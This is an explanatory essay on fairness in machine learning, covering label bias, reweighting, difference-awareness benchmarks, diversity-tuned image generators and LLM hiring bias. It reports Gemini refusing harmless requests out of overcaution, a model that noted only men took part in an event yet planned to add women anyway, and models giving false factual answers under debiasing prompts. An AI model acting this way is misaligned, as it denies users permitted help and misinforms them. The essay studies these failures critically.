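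An employer who suspects biased records therefore needs to know what kind of bias they contain before choosing a fairness rule. The employer also needs a lot of data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested equalized odds on simulated data with under-representation bias, a 20% minority and 40% noise. The constrained model agreed with the best rule in 84% of cases on average with 300 training examples, and in 98% with 30,000. With 3,000 examples and mild bias, a model without the constraint did better.

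### When the groups really differ

The theorem assumes that equal shares of both groups would succeed. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that this may not be realistic everywhere. However, they cite evidence that some groups commit certain crimes at similar rates but are arrested at very different rates.

If the supervisors in the example made no mistakes, only 40 of group B's 100 strong applicants and 10 of its weak ones would succeed. The records are the same as before, so the program learns the same two rules, but this time the records are correct. The constraint lowers true accuracy from 79% to 77% because the firm hires 100 people from group B, 60 of whom fail.

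The truth could also lie between these cases. If x of the 60 recorded failures among group B's strong applicants are really successes, the constraint changes the number of correct decisions by

(40 + x) − (60 − x) = 2x − 20

With x = 40, as in the original example, this is a gain of 60. With x = 0, it is a loss of 20. The constraint breaks even at x = 10, when supervisors have wrongly failed one in five of the strong applicants who succeeded. So the firm can expect the constraint to improve accuracy without believing that the groups are exactly alike, as long as it believes that supervisors made this mistake more often than that.

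Real differences can create a trade-off even when the most accurate rule hires from both groups. Suppose the records are correct and strong applicants succeed 80% of the time in either group, but only a quarter of group B is strong. A rule that hires all the strong applicants and no one else is right 80% of the time. It hires 80% of the group A applicants who would succeed but only 57% of those in group B, because a larger share of group B's potential successes are weak applicants. To equalise these shares with the fewest errors, the firm would have to hire 80 weak applicants from group B, of whom 64 would fail. Accuracy would drop to about 75%.

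Akpinar and colleagues found the same problem in simulations that also included under-representation bias. When the best rule would select 50% of the minority and 80% of the majority, the constrained model matched its decisions in only 42% of minority cases, even with 30,000 training examples.

### Correcting the data before training

The firm could repair the records instead of constraining the program. Blum and Stangl examine one such method, reweighting, which counts each of group B's recorded successes more than once so that the two groups have the same success rate. In the label-bias example, group B has 50 recorded successes and 150 recorded failures, so each success counts three times. Group B's strong applicants then have 120 successes and 60 failures, and its weak applicants have 30 successes and 90 failures. With these counts, the program hires the right people without a fairness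 constraint.

Reweighting can fail when two biases offset each other. Imagine that a quarter of group B truly succeeds, but supervisors mark half of those successes as failures, and two thirds of the true failures are missing from the data. The recorded success rate is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing even though the records are badly wrong.

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, go further and alter people's characteristics as well as their outcomes. They try to estimate what the data would look like if group membership had no effect on anything that influences the decision. One of their methods, called warping, preserves each person's rank within their group. If a Black applicant's debt is at the median for Black applicants, the method replaces it with the median for White applicants. The program then learns from the altered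 data.

They first tested this on simulated loan applications, where they could also generate data without group effects. They trained models on the biased data with increasingly strong penalties for giving the groups different average predictions. The fairer models predicted worse on biased test data but better on both the data without group effects and the corrected data.

The researchers then used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders approved 67.9% of White applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. A model trained on the original data had gaps of 11 to 19 percentage points between the groups on four measures of fairness. With corrected data, the largest gap was 2.5 points. AUC measures how well a model ranks applicants, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.716 on the original data and 0.712 or 0.713 on the corrected data.

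This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the correction removes the group gap from the outcomes that the researchers use to score the model. A fair model is almost bound to do well on such a test. The outcome was also the lender's decision, not repayment, so we can't tell from the results whether the additional borrowers would have repaid.

The method also needs a causal diagram of what group membership affects, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that race and sex may not be separable from their supposed effects. Leininger and colleagues treat every effect of group membership as unjust, though they note that others would leave some of those effects in place. If Black applicants have more debt because of past discrimination, a lender may agree that the difference is unjust and still find that it predicts who can repay.

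### Small trade-offs in practice

Fairness can also cost little for reasons that have nothing to do with faulty records. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes that could help only a small share of those in need:

- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of going to jail in Johnson County, Kansas;
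- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California;
- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out of school in El Salvador;
- advice for 1,000 American classroom projects at risk of missing their funding targets, a hypothetical programme based on real data.

Before any adjustment, the models missed people in need much more often in some groups than in others. In Kansas, the models identified a 50% larger share of the white people who would go to jail than of the others. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each group so that people in need had an equal chance of selection, and tested the thresholds on later data. In all four cases, the share of selected people who truly needed help changed by less than one percentage point.

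Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that scarcity is part of the explanation. When a programme has few places, many people just below the threshold need help nearly as much as those just above it. If an agency with 500 places replaces 50 people who have a 52% risk with 50 from another group who have a 50% risk, it reaches on average only one fewer person in need. The researchers expect larger losses when a programme selects more of the population, or when a model predicts much less well for one group. That may help explain the contrast between Broward County, where the rules detained 30% of defendants, and El Salvador, where the programme could reach only about 3% of students.

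The researchers measured accuracy against the same kind of records that the models learned from. Their results therefore don't support the claim that faulty records create the trade-off, but they show that the trade-off can be tiny even if the records are correct.

Better information can improve fairness and accuracy together. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied American property taxes using 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023. Local assessors estimate what each home is worth, and owners pay tax in proportion to the estimate. Assessors often know too little to tell a cheap home from an expensive one. If they value a $100,000 house and a $300,000 house at $200,000 each, the first owner pays tax on twice the home's value and the second on two thirds. More accurate estimates would usually make the tax fairer, meaning that owners of cheap homes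 would no longer pay a higher rate than owners of expensive ones.

The researchers compared two models in each of 2,059 counties. One used three characteristics of a property, such as its floor area and year of construction, and the other used up to twelve more. With the extra characteristics, accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. In a second experiment, the researchers added neighbourhood data from the Census to the assessors' estimates. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those 238.

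Successful appeals make property tax assessments more accurate, but they make the tax less fair when they mostly lower the bills of wealthy owners. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth.

Smith and colleagues improved the information in the models without correcting the sale prices that the models had to predict, which may also be biased. They cite research showing that appraisers value homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods up to 23% lower than comparable homes elsewhere. More accurate assessments would still lower tax bills in many of these neighbourhoods, because assessors currently value homes there above even their sale prices. But an assessment that exactly matched a discriminatory price would count as perfectly accurate and perfectly fair.

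## The case for deciding by context

The same fairness constraint can help or harm depending on facts that aren't in the records. In the earlier example of a firm whose supervisors may have marked down group B's good work, the constraint improved decisions if they had and worsened them if they hadn't. The diversity bonus was likewise harmless only when the villages were alike. A system that always applies such a rule will sometimes be wrong, and so will one that never does. The fourth position is that a system should first decide whether group membership matters to the question, and then choose how to treat the groups.

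Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, illustrate this with two hiring questions. A Catholic diocese asks whether it may favour Catholics when it hires a director of religious education, and a manager asks whether to consider ethnicity when choosing a software engineer. Because religion is relevant to the first job and ethnicity is irrelevant to the second, a model that gives both questions the same answer gets one of them wrong.

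### Questions of fact and questions of value

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) gives examples of models that treated groups alike where they in fact differ. Claude said that the American military has the same fitness requirements for men and women, and Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China.

Developers had little reason to notice such mistakes. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. One required a model to be equally willing to date people of any age or gender. Such benchmarks are easy to build because a developer only has to swap one group's name for another's and check whether the answer changes.

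The researchers built eight new benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. Four are descriptive, meaning their questions have factual answers, and four are normative, meaning the right answers depend on values.

| Kind | Subject | Example of a question that calls for a distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Religion | Which of two countries had a higher percentage of Christians in 2010? |
| Factual | Occupations | Which racial group was overrepresented among social service assistants in 2020? |
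| Factual | American law | To which religious group may a synagogue restrict its search for a director? |
| Factual | Asylum | Which religious group had the better claim of persecution in a given country? |
| Value-based | Stereotypes | Which of two assumptions about people would be more harmful? |
| Value-based | Offensive remarks | Is the same insult worse when it is about Africans or Europeans? |
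| Value-based | Affirmative action | Should there be more effort to recruit Black or White management analysts? |
| Value-based | Cultural appropriation | Should a Lakota or a white American avoid wearing a war bonnet to a party? |

Wang and colleagues left out a third kind of question, common in older benchmarks, in which a model completes phrases such as "The woman worked as". These questions don't specify whether the answers should reflect the actual labour market or an ideal one, so nobody can say which completions are correct.

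Each new benchmark has 1,000 questions that call for distinguishing between two groups and 1,000 that call for treating them equally. The model can choose one group, choose the other, or answer that they are alike.

| | Right group | Wrong group | Alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question calls for a distinction | A | B | C |

| | First group | Second group | Alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question calls for equal treatment | D | E | F |

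The letters stand for the number of answers of each type, and the two scores are

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

Difference awareness is the share of needed distinctions that the model gets right. Contextual awareness falls when the model draws distinctions where it shouldn't. Random guessing scores a third on both measures.

Neither score is enough on its own. A model that draws only ten distinctions, all of them correct, scores 1% for difference awareness and 100% for contextual awareness. A model that singles out a group in every question, and picks the right group whenever there is one, scores 100% for difference awareness but 50% for contextual awareness.

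### When telling a model to be fair makes it worse

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Two, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on the older fairness tests but seldom reached 0.75 on the new ones. Models that did better on a test of general knowledge also had better contextual awareness, but not better difference awareness.

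The researchers then added four debiasing prompts to three of the larger models. One prompt told the model that it was illegal to consider any protected characteristic. These prompts lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, particularly on the value-based questions.

Some of this is just models following instructions, since a model told not to consider race will naturally answer that no group needs extra recruitment. But the prompts also made models give wrong answers to factual questions they had answered correctly before. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would switch to answering that neither sex was. An employer who used it to find out where women were missing would get worse information because the prompt asked it to be fair.

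By contrast, prompts that encouraged distinctions raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. The models drew more distinctions everywhere but were no better at telling when a distinction was appropriate.

### Deciding in two steps

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, propose that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier answer. To prevent this, their method splits the task into two steps. The model first reads the philosopher John Rawls's two principles of justice and labels the question "liberty", for equal treatment, or "difference". It then answers the question, with an instruction to use its own judgement.

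In tests on ten models and the four value-based benchmarks, the two-step method had the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 model-benchmark pairs. The other methods tested included a prompt that showed the model two solved examples from the same benchmark.

It did less well on questions that called for equal treatment. The next table shows the results averaged over the ten models. The last two columns show the results when the researchers replaced the model's own label with the correct or the incorrect one before the second step.

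| Benchmark | Difference awareness, one step | Two steps | Overall accuracy, one step | Two steps | Two steps, correct label | Two steps, incorrect label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 33% | 52% | 29% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Offensive remarks | 24% | 53% | 60% | 72% | 73% | 70% |
| Affirmative action | 57% | 85% | 55% | 55% | 77% | 38% |
| Cultural appropriation | 43% | 54% | 65% | 64% | 76% | 56% |

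On affirmative action, difference awareness rose by 28 percentage points while accuracy didn't change. Eight of the ten models labelled more than 96% of these questions "difference", although that label was right for only half. Their accuracy rose on that half and fell by as much on the other. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 60% to 52%.

Correcting the label helped a lot on the affirmative action and cultural appropriation benchmarks but hardly mattered on the other two, where even the wrong label did little damage. Oddly, Kimi K2.6 labelled only one of the 2,000 questions on cultural appropriation "difference" but still drew the right distinction in 79% of the cases that needed one.

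So the models often did not treat their first answer as binding on the second. One possible reason is that "liberty" is a confusing name for equal treatment, especially in a question about who is free to wear a war bonnet. Another is that some of the improvement came from the instruction to exercise judgement, which the one-step prompts lacked. Adding that instruction to a one-step prompt would be an easy way to test the second explanation.

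In seven of the models, Zhang and colleagues also kept each question fixed, swapped the label, and found the artificial neurons whose activity changed most. Disabling 100 of these neurons per layer lowered difference awareness by 14 points on average, compared with 1.4 points for random neurons. When the models answered in one step, six of the seven leaned towards equal treatment in over 70% of the scenarios. These results fit the idea that models can draw distinctions but don't by default, although some of the neurons may respond to the words "liberty" and "difference" more than to the principles.

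Pan and colleagues trained models to make the first decision. Before training, Llama 3 8B answered that group differences mattered in 88.6% of questions, but they mattered in only 50.2%. Training on explanations from another model, followed by the repairs described below, raised its accuracy from 39.0% to 68.8%. Part of the gain came from answering in a usable form, which the original model failed to do 27% of the time. The rest came from questions that called for equal treatment, since accuracy on the others stayed at about 65%.

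The trained model answered 97% of the value-based questions correctly but only 65% of the factual ones. It had learned the benchmark's values far better than it had learned facts about groups, which an AI needs to make allocation decisions.

The training also caused what Pan and colleagues call harm drift, in which the model's decisions improved but its explanations became more offensive. In the diocese example, the original model wrongly answered that only qualifications should count. The trained model correctly answered that religion was relevant, but justified this by claiming that Catholics have superior moral understanding. The researchers had the other model write safer explanations for such cases and trained on those too, which reduced harm drift cases by 73%.

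### A diversity instruction where history fixes the answer

Image generation provides the clearest example of a diversity rule that ignores context. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people. Users who asked for Nazi-era German soldiers had received racially diverse groups, and requests for America's Founding Fathers had produced non-white figures, according to MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024).

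Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, so that someone who asked for football players wouldn't get players of only one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range would be wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the problem in two other image generators, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion. They assembled 756 groups of participants in historical events, used Wikipedia to establish who had taken part, and asked for pictures with and without a diversity instruction. On average, the instructions lowered factual accuracy by 11% and nearly tripled the number of demographic groups shown in excess of the number actually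 present.

One of their measures checks whether a picture correctly includes each racial group or sex that took part and leaves out each one that didn't. With seven racial categories, a picture of White and Black people at an event where everyone was White gets six out of seven, or 86%. The next table shows this measure for DALL-E 3 with one of the two diversity instructions.

| Prompt | Accuracy on race | Accuracy on gender |
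|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 65% | 78% |
| Diversity instruction | 56% | 70% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 63% | 72% |
| The same, with facts from a language model's memory | 61% | 78% |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 69% | 79% |

Step-by-step reasoning recovered most of the loss on race but little of it on gender. In some cases, the language model's reasoning included the fact that only men had taken part, but the model gave priority to the diversity instruction and planned how to add women anyway.

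The best remedy was to have a language model read Wikipedia passages about the participants and add what it found to the image prompt. With this help, DALL-E 3 was more accurate than it had been with no diversity instruction. The exact percentages may be somewhat off, because a program guessed the race and sex of the generated faces.

Google announced in August 2024 that Gemini would again generate pictures of people (Axios, *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people*, 2024). Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements and better tests but doesn't explain how the system now decides when to show a range of people.

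The episode also influenced American policy. A July 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to buy only AI models that are neutral and nonpartisan, according to TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*. The order's text in the Federal Register (2025) cites pictures that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, and attributes them to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy.

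By then, the opposite mistake was more common. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested nine image generators on 60 short prompts. Some prompts, such as "farmer", left race and gender open, while others, such as "pope" or "samurai", settled one of them. Nearly all the generators got the settled cases right, but most showed too narrow a range of people in the open ones. Adobe's Firefly showed the widest range, but it also most often got the settled cases wrong, as Gemini had.

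The researchers then tried to widen the range of Stable Diffusion 3.5's images. Adding random races and genders to every request repeated Google's error. Having a language model first determine what each prompt left open, and then rewrite the prompt accordingly, did best on both kinds of mistake. So at least for simple prompts, a system can gain diversity without losing accuracy if it first works out what the prompt leaves open.

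Diversity and factual accuracy don't always conflict in disputes about pictures. *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) reports that some people preferred a diverse crowd of worshippers of Jesus because it seemed truer to life. The request left unclear whether the crowd should look like people in first-century Judea or like Christians today.

### How many chief executives should be women?

Even when a prompt clearly leaves gender open, someone has to decide what range is appropriate. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked each of six language models 30 times to invent an American chief executive. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women hold 33.0% of chief executive jobs in the United States and make up 49.8% of the population.

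Zheng and colleagues argue that an evaluator has to justify a target before calling these results fair or unfair. The evaluator must decide what the characters are for, whose representation counts, how much weight each person gets, and which data to use.

The 33% figure would suit a simulation of the current workforce. For ordinary fiction, they reject it as a default because it partly reflects past discrimination and barriers to promotion. They prefer the resident population because the story's setting identifies the public it represents. A third option is to give every category an equal share, but the result depends on how the evaluator draws the categories. With four religions, each gets 25%. If the evaluator splits one religion into two denominations, each of the five categories gets 20%, and the divided religion gets 40% in total.

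The researchers collected 51,840 outputs covering twelve places and six roles to see how much the target matters. They scored race, religion and sexual orientation on a scale from 0, a perfect match with the target, to 1, no overlap. The models averaged between 0.51 and 0.61 when the target was the resident population. Changing the target to equal shares for each category changed the individual scores by about 0.3 on average, although the outputs were the same. A developer could therefore make a model look much fairer or less fair by choosing another target.

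The stratification index also involves this kind of choice, because its ideal is an even spread of each village across the four job classes.

### What alignment training does to hiring

Developers might hope that alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human norms, also teaches it to judge context. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on hiring for 177 American occupations. Each model chose one candidate from each of 70,800 pairs of résumés, which stated the candidates' gender, race and disability status.

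Ten of the comparisons were between an aligned model and the same model before alignment. The first two columns of figures in the next table are approximate values derived from the changes reported for those pairs. The last column comes from a review of 169 experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers.

| Candidate | Models before alignment | Models after alignment | Human employers |
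|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, compared with a man | +3% | +13% | +4% |
| Black, compared with White | +2% | +10% | −32% |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | −3% | −8% | −41% |

These are differences in the odds of selection between otherwise identical candidates. An advantage of 13% means a woman would be chosen over an otherwise identical man about 53 times in 100. Alignment increased the advantage by 396% for women and 413% for Black candidates, and it increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

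Those percentages overstate how much alignment increased the weight of identity relative to qualifications. Before alignment, the models chose almost at random, and alignment increased the weight of every qualification by between 235% and 352%. The effects of gender and race grew somewhat faster than that. The disability penalty grew more slowly, so it became smaller relative to the effect of a year's education, even though disabled candidates lost more jobs because of it than before alignment.

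The researchers suggest that the training data help explain the difference between groups. They examined the safety portion of the alignment data for Olmo 3, a model whose developers published all of that data. Conversations arguing for a group's equality were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one family of models, and nobody has yet shown that adding such conversations would remove the penalty.

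The models also resembled employers who practise statistical discrimination. They gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same skills, but penalised them more for a résumé with no work experience. Wang, Shen and Thaler leave open whether the beliefs behind this pattern are accurate.

None of this looks like judgement about context. A model that decided by context would favour a group when the employer's policy or the job called for it, and would otherwise treat identical candidates alike. Alignment instead made the advantage for women grow with an occupation's pay and, to a lesser extent, its size, and it worsened the disability penalty most in the occupations where disabled workers are most common. Its effects otherwise varied little between jobs. Aligned models therefore seem to err in both directions, often answering that groups are alike when a question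 calls for a distinction, but treating identical candidates differently when they have to choose between them.

### When there is no answer key

The two-step method works best when someone can supply the correct first step. Benchmark designers can, because they wrote the questions, but their answers to the value-based questions also reflect their own views. Wang and colleagues assume, for instance, that an insult that fits a stereotype does more harm than one that doesn't. They acknowledge that others may disagree, and recommend that users pick the benchmarks that match their purpose. An employer who opposes affirmative action, for example, would want a model that scores badly on the affirmative action benchmark.

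The factual benchmarks are limited in a different way because their questions about occupations concern who holds a job today. That may reflect past exclusion, as with the port's stonemasons, rather than who succeeds in the job. A model could answer every question correctly and still be a poor guide to hiring.

The town's hiring consultant has even less information. No encyclopedia covers the Tufas and Wekis, and the consultant isn't told whether the villages differ, so it must first estimate this statistically from how its hires turn out. A habitual preference for one label, like the one Zhang and colleagues found, would do real damage, because a consultant that always answered "difference" would segregate identical villages, and one that always answered "alike" would put people in jobs where they fail.

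It could still decide sensibly without being sure. Let q be the probability that the villages really differ, and L the number of good hires that mixing them would lose if they do. Let V be the number of good hires that the town would give up to avoid segregating identical villages. Mixing is the better choice when

q × L < (1 − q) × V, or equivalently q < V / (V + L)

Suppose V is 6. In the version of the game where success rates run from 75% to 90%, an even spread loses three good hires out of 36, so the consultant should mix the villages unless it is more than 67% sure that they differ. In the hidden-match example, an even spread loses 24, so the consultant should mix only if it is less than 20% sure that they differ.

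The formula favors sorting because it assumes that a consultant who sorts already knows which village suits which job. If the consultant might get the matches wrong, sorting gains less and mixing is worthwhile at higher values of q. Either way, the consultant must estimate q from at most forty results.

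## Can a system tell whether a group difference is real?

The consultant may still be unsure after forty results because forty is too few, in which case more hiring would eventually give the answer. But if the results fit several explanations equally well, even a million more of the same kind would not help.

### How many hires it takes

Suppose an employer wants to compare the success rates of two groups, p₁ and p₂, with a conventional statistical test. By the usual standards, the test should give a false alarm only 5% of the time when the groups are alike and should detect a real difference 80% of the time. The number of hires it needs from each group is then roughly

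n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 follows from the 5% and the 80%. To tell a success rate of 90% from one of 75%, the employer needs 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1875) / 0.0225, or about 97 hires from each group. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small gaps take far more hires to detect.

| Success rates of the two groups | Hires needed from each group | Good hires lost per 100 by mixing the groups evenly |
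|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 3 | 40 |
| 90% and 50% | 17 | 20 |
| 90% and 75% | 97 | 7.5 |
| 90% and 85% | 683 | 2.5 |
| 90% and 89% | about 14,700 | 0.5 |

The hiring game has sixteen combinations of village and job class, so forty hires give an average of 2.5 per combination. That is nearly enough to detect a gap between 90% and 10%, but far too few to detect the other gaps. Making 97 hires for every combination would take 1,552 vacancies. The consultant would also have 24 pairs of villages to compare, six in each job class. If the villages were all alike, tests with a 5% error rate would produce 1.2 false alarms on average, so a careful consultant would need a stricter test and more hires.

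The last column of the table makes the problem look less hopeless, because an employer can detect a large gap after a few hires and loses very little per decision by ignoring a tiny one. Medium-sized gaps are the hard cases. A hospital that hires 100 nurses a year, half from each of two groups, would need about two years to detect a gap between 90% and 75%, but nearly fourteen years to detect one between 90% and 85%. Mixing the groups for that long would lose it about 34 good hires, and the gap could easily change in the meantime.

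### What the models learned from their own hires

Wu and colleagues' test with village success rates from 75% to 90% falls in this difficult range. The next table shows how often GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named each village when asked which was best for a job.

| Village that the model named | After 40 hires | After 80 hires |
|---|---|---|
| Best (90%) | 26.3% | 26.2% |
| Second best (85%) | 29.0% | 30.5% |
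| Third best (80%) | 21.5% | 24.4% |
| Worst (75%) | 23.3% | 18.9% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time in every row. Even a consultant that hired evenly across villages would often be wrong. If it hired two people from each village in each class, named the village with the best record and broke ties at random, it would be right 31% of the time. That would rise to 34% with three people from each village in each class, and to 39% with five, which takes eighty hires.

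The models' score after forty hires is therefore only somewhat worse than the best score the data allowed. Their failure to improve with eighty is stronger evidence against them, especially since they were told from the start that they would make eighty hires. They named the worst village less often in the longer game, so they had learned something, but little that would help a town. Hires based on their answers would have succeeded 83.2% of the time, compared with 82.5% for villages chosen at random.

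Wu and colleagues attribute this to the strong influence of early feedback. A newer model might plan its hires better, but it would have the same shortage of data.

### Why a model's expectations are not evidence

A consultant with little data could rely on what it already believes. This is sensible if the belief rests on earlier evidence, such as a head nurse's experience of supervising hundreds of nurses. A language model also has expectations about real groups, but they come from its training text, not from comparable experience.

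To see how these expectations affect hiring, Wu and colleagues replaced the four villages with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. They replaced the jobs with four classes of work stereotypically associated with those groups: medicine, low-status work such as cleaning sewers, domestic and manual work, and technology. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again sorted applicants heavily by group, with stratification indices from 1.21 to 1.52.

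This time the models sorted the groups into jobs in much the same way in every game. They scored between 0.14 and 0.30 on a measure of how much each group's mix of jobs changes between games, where 0 means no change. In the refugee version, which used small ethnic groups that few people have heard of, the scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.59. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly reproduced existing stereotypes when the groups were familiar.

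The thirty games agree because the model began each one with the same expectations, so they are not thirty independent pieces of evidence. Applicants from every group succeeded nine times in ten at every job, so the feedback appeared to confirm whatever expectations the model started with. For example, most Asian applicants hired as programmers succeeded, but most would also have succeeded as nannies.

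Researchers can sometimes check an expected group difference against the facts. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that online media portray women as younger than men across occupations, although the US Census shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. They also had ChatGPT write roughly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. According to Nature Asia (2025), ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average, and when it rated the résumés, it scored older men above women.

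The census made that error easy to find, but for most jobs nobody has published success rates by group.

### The people nobody hired

An employer that hires more people can still get the wrong answer if it chooses whom to hire. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem, known as selective labels, in which the data for judging a new decision system come from the decisions of the old one. An employer sees how people perform only if it hires them, just as a court sees whether defendants reoffend only if it releases them.

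In the game, exploration can fix this shortage. Applicants from the same village are interchangeable, so the Wekis the consultant hires are a fair sample of the rest. Real employers choose people partly on impressions they never write down, and the people they hire may differ from those they reject.

Suppose 100 Tufas and 100 Wekis apply to a firm. It hires 80 Tufas, of whom 72 (90%) succeed, and 20 Wekis, of whom 15 (75%) succeed. Nobody knows how the other 20 Tufas and 80 Wekis would have done. Depending on how many of them would have succeeded, the true success rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 72% to 92% for Tufas and from 15% to 95% for Wekis. The firm may have picked out the few good Wekis, or it may have hired people with connections and missed the best. Data on a hundred times as many applicants would not narrow these ranges if the firm hired in the same way.

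Retraining a system on its own hires can make matters worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give a simple example in which everyone would succeed, but 90% of people are of one type and 10% of another. The model has one adjustable number, which can't go below zero. Raising it increases the rarer type's score and lowers the common type's. Retraining on everybody would set the number to zero, and the model would accept both types. But if the number starts even slightly above zero, the model accepts only the rarer type. All of them succeed, so retraining on them pushes the number to the highest value allowed, as far as it can get from the correct value of zero.

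Valdrighi and colleagues propose that the model also account for the people it rejected, by assuming the worst within a plausible range for their chances of success. They prove that retraining then keeps the model within a certain distance of the right one, and that this distance shrinks as the range narrows. In a simulation of lending, the method did almost as well as knowing every applicant's outcome. But it depends on a believable range, and without outside knowledge the range is 0% to 100%.

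The same gap in the data affects the frontier between fairness and accuracy. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that without assumptions about how earlier decision-makers chose people, the data determine only a range of possible frontiers. To get a single frontier, an analyst has to add assumptions, mainly that decision-makers did not rely on relevant information missing from the data, as Li and colleagues assumed of recruiters.

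An employer may not need to know the exact frontier to improve its current yes-or-no rule. In some cases, the data are enough to show that the rule is not on the frontier. Liu and colleagues show how to build an alternative that makes fewer errors for both groups without widening the gap in selection rates, whatever the missing outcomes turn out to be.

Another solution is to collect outcomes from decision-makers who choose differently. Chen, Li and Mao (2023) point out in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that someone rejected by one decision-maker might have been accepted by another. If cases are assigned more or less at random, we can observe outcomes for people whom lenient decision-makers accept but strict ones would reject. Suppose a second manager at the firm sees 100 similar Wekis and hires 60, of whom 48 succeed. The range of possible success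 rates for Wekis then narrows from 15–95% to 48–88%. This method gives no information about applicants whom every manager would reject, and Chen and colleagues warn that an exact answer requires overly strong assumptions.

### Records that fit two explanations

Even if the firm hired everyone, label bias could still hide the true success rate. If 90% of Wekis succeed but supervisors mark one in six of those successes as failures, the recorded rate is 75%, just as it would be if 75% succeeded and the marking were fair. Any set of records is as likely in one case as in the other, so no number of records can show which is true.

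*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the same point about diagnoses. According to the article, label bias can't be detected from purely observational data, so other evidence is needed, such as a planned experiment, a second measure of health or a close review of some of the records. Similarly, an employer could have supervisors mark work without knowing who did it. If the gap disappears, biased marking probably caused it. Blind marking is easier for translation than for nursing, where the supervisor usually sees the nurse.

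An accurately measured gap can also mislead if the data leave out what explains it. In the port, the gap between the two groups of interpreters came entirely from fluency in the sailors' language. A court that never recorded fluency could keep collecting results and measure the gap more precisely without learning what explained it.

Giving a system more information about each person may therefore help. Wu and colleagues tried this in the refugee version of the game. When the models knew only each person's ethnic group, the average stratification index was 1.13.

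| Information added | Average fall in stratification index |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.59 |
| Age and education | 0.70 |
| Hair colour | 0.25 |
| Tattoo shape | 0.44 |
| Hair colour and tattoo shape | 0.42 |

When given age and education, most models came close to random assignment, though Gemini and Claude stayed at around 0.7. Hair colour and tattoos helped less, so Wu and colleagues infer that models respond to how relevant the information is.

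But tattoo shape reduced sorting about as much as age did, although there is no obvious way it would help anyone settle in Yellowknife. Part of the effect may have come from giving the models another trait to link to good and bad results. The researchers assigned ages and education levels at random, and apparently neither affected success. A model that stopped sorting people by ethnicity could have started sorting them by education, with just as little reason, and an index that compares only ethnic groups would not detect it.

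### The same decisions for different reasons

An auditor often can't tell from a system's choices whether it has found a real difference. Bohren and colleagues show in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that accurate beliefs, inaccurate beliefs and prejudice can all produce exactly the same decisions.

Their model uses Phelps's formula, but with the employer's belief about the group average in place of the actual average. The employer hires anyone whose estimated skill meets a standard, and a prejudiced employer sets a higher standard for one group. The next example uses their numbers multiplied by ten. The test score has a weight of 0.8 and the believed average 0.2. All three employers think that Tufas average 50 and hire any Tufa with an estimated skill of 60, which requires a test score of 62.5.

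| Employer | Believed average for Wekis | Standard for Wekis | Score a Weki needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced | 50 | 64 | 67.5 |
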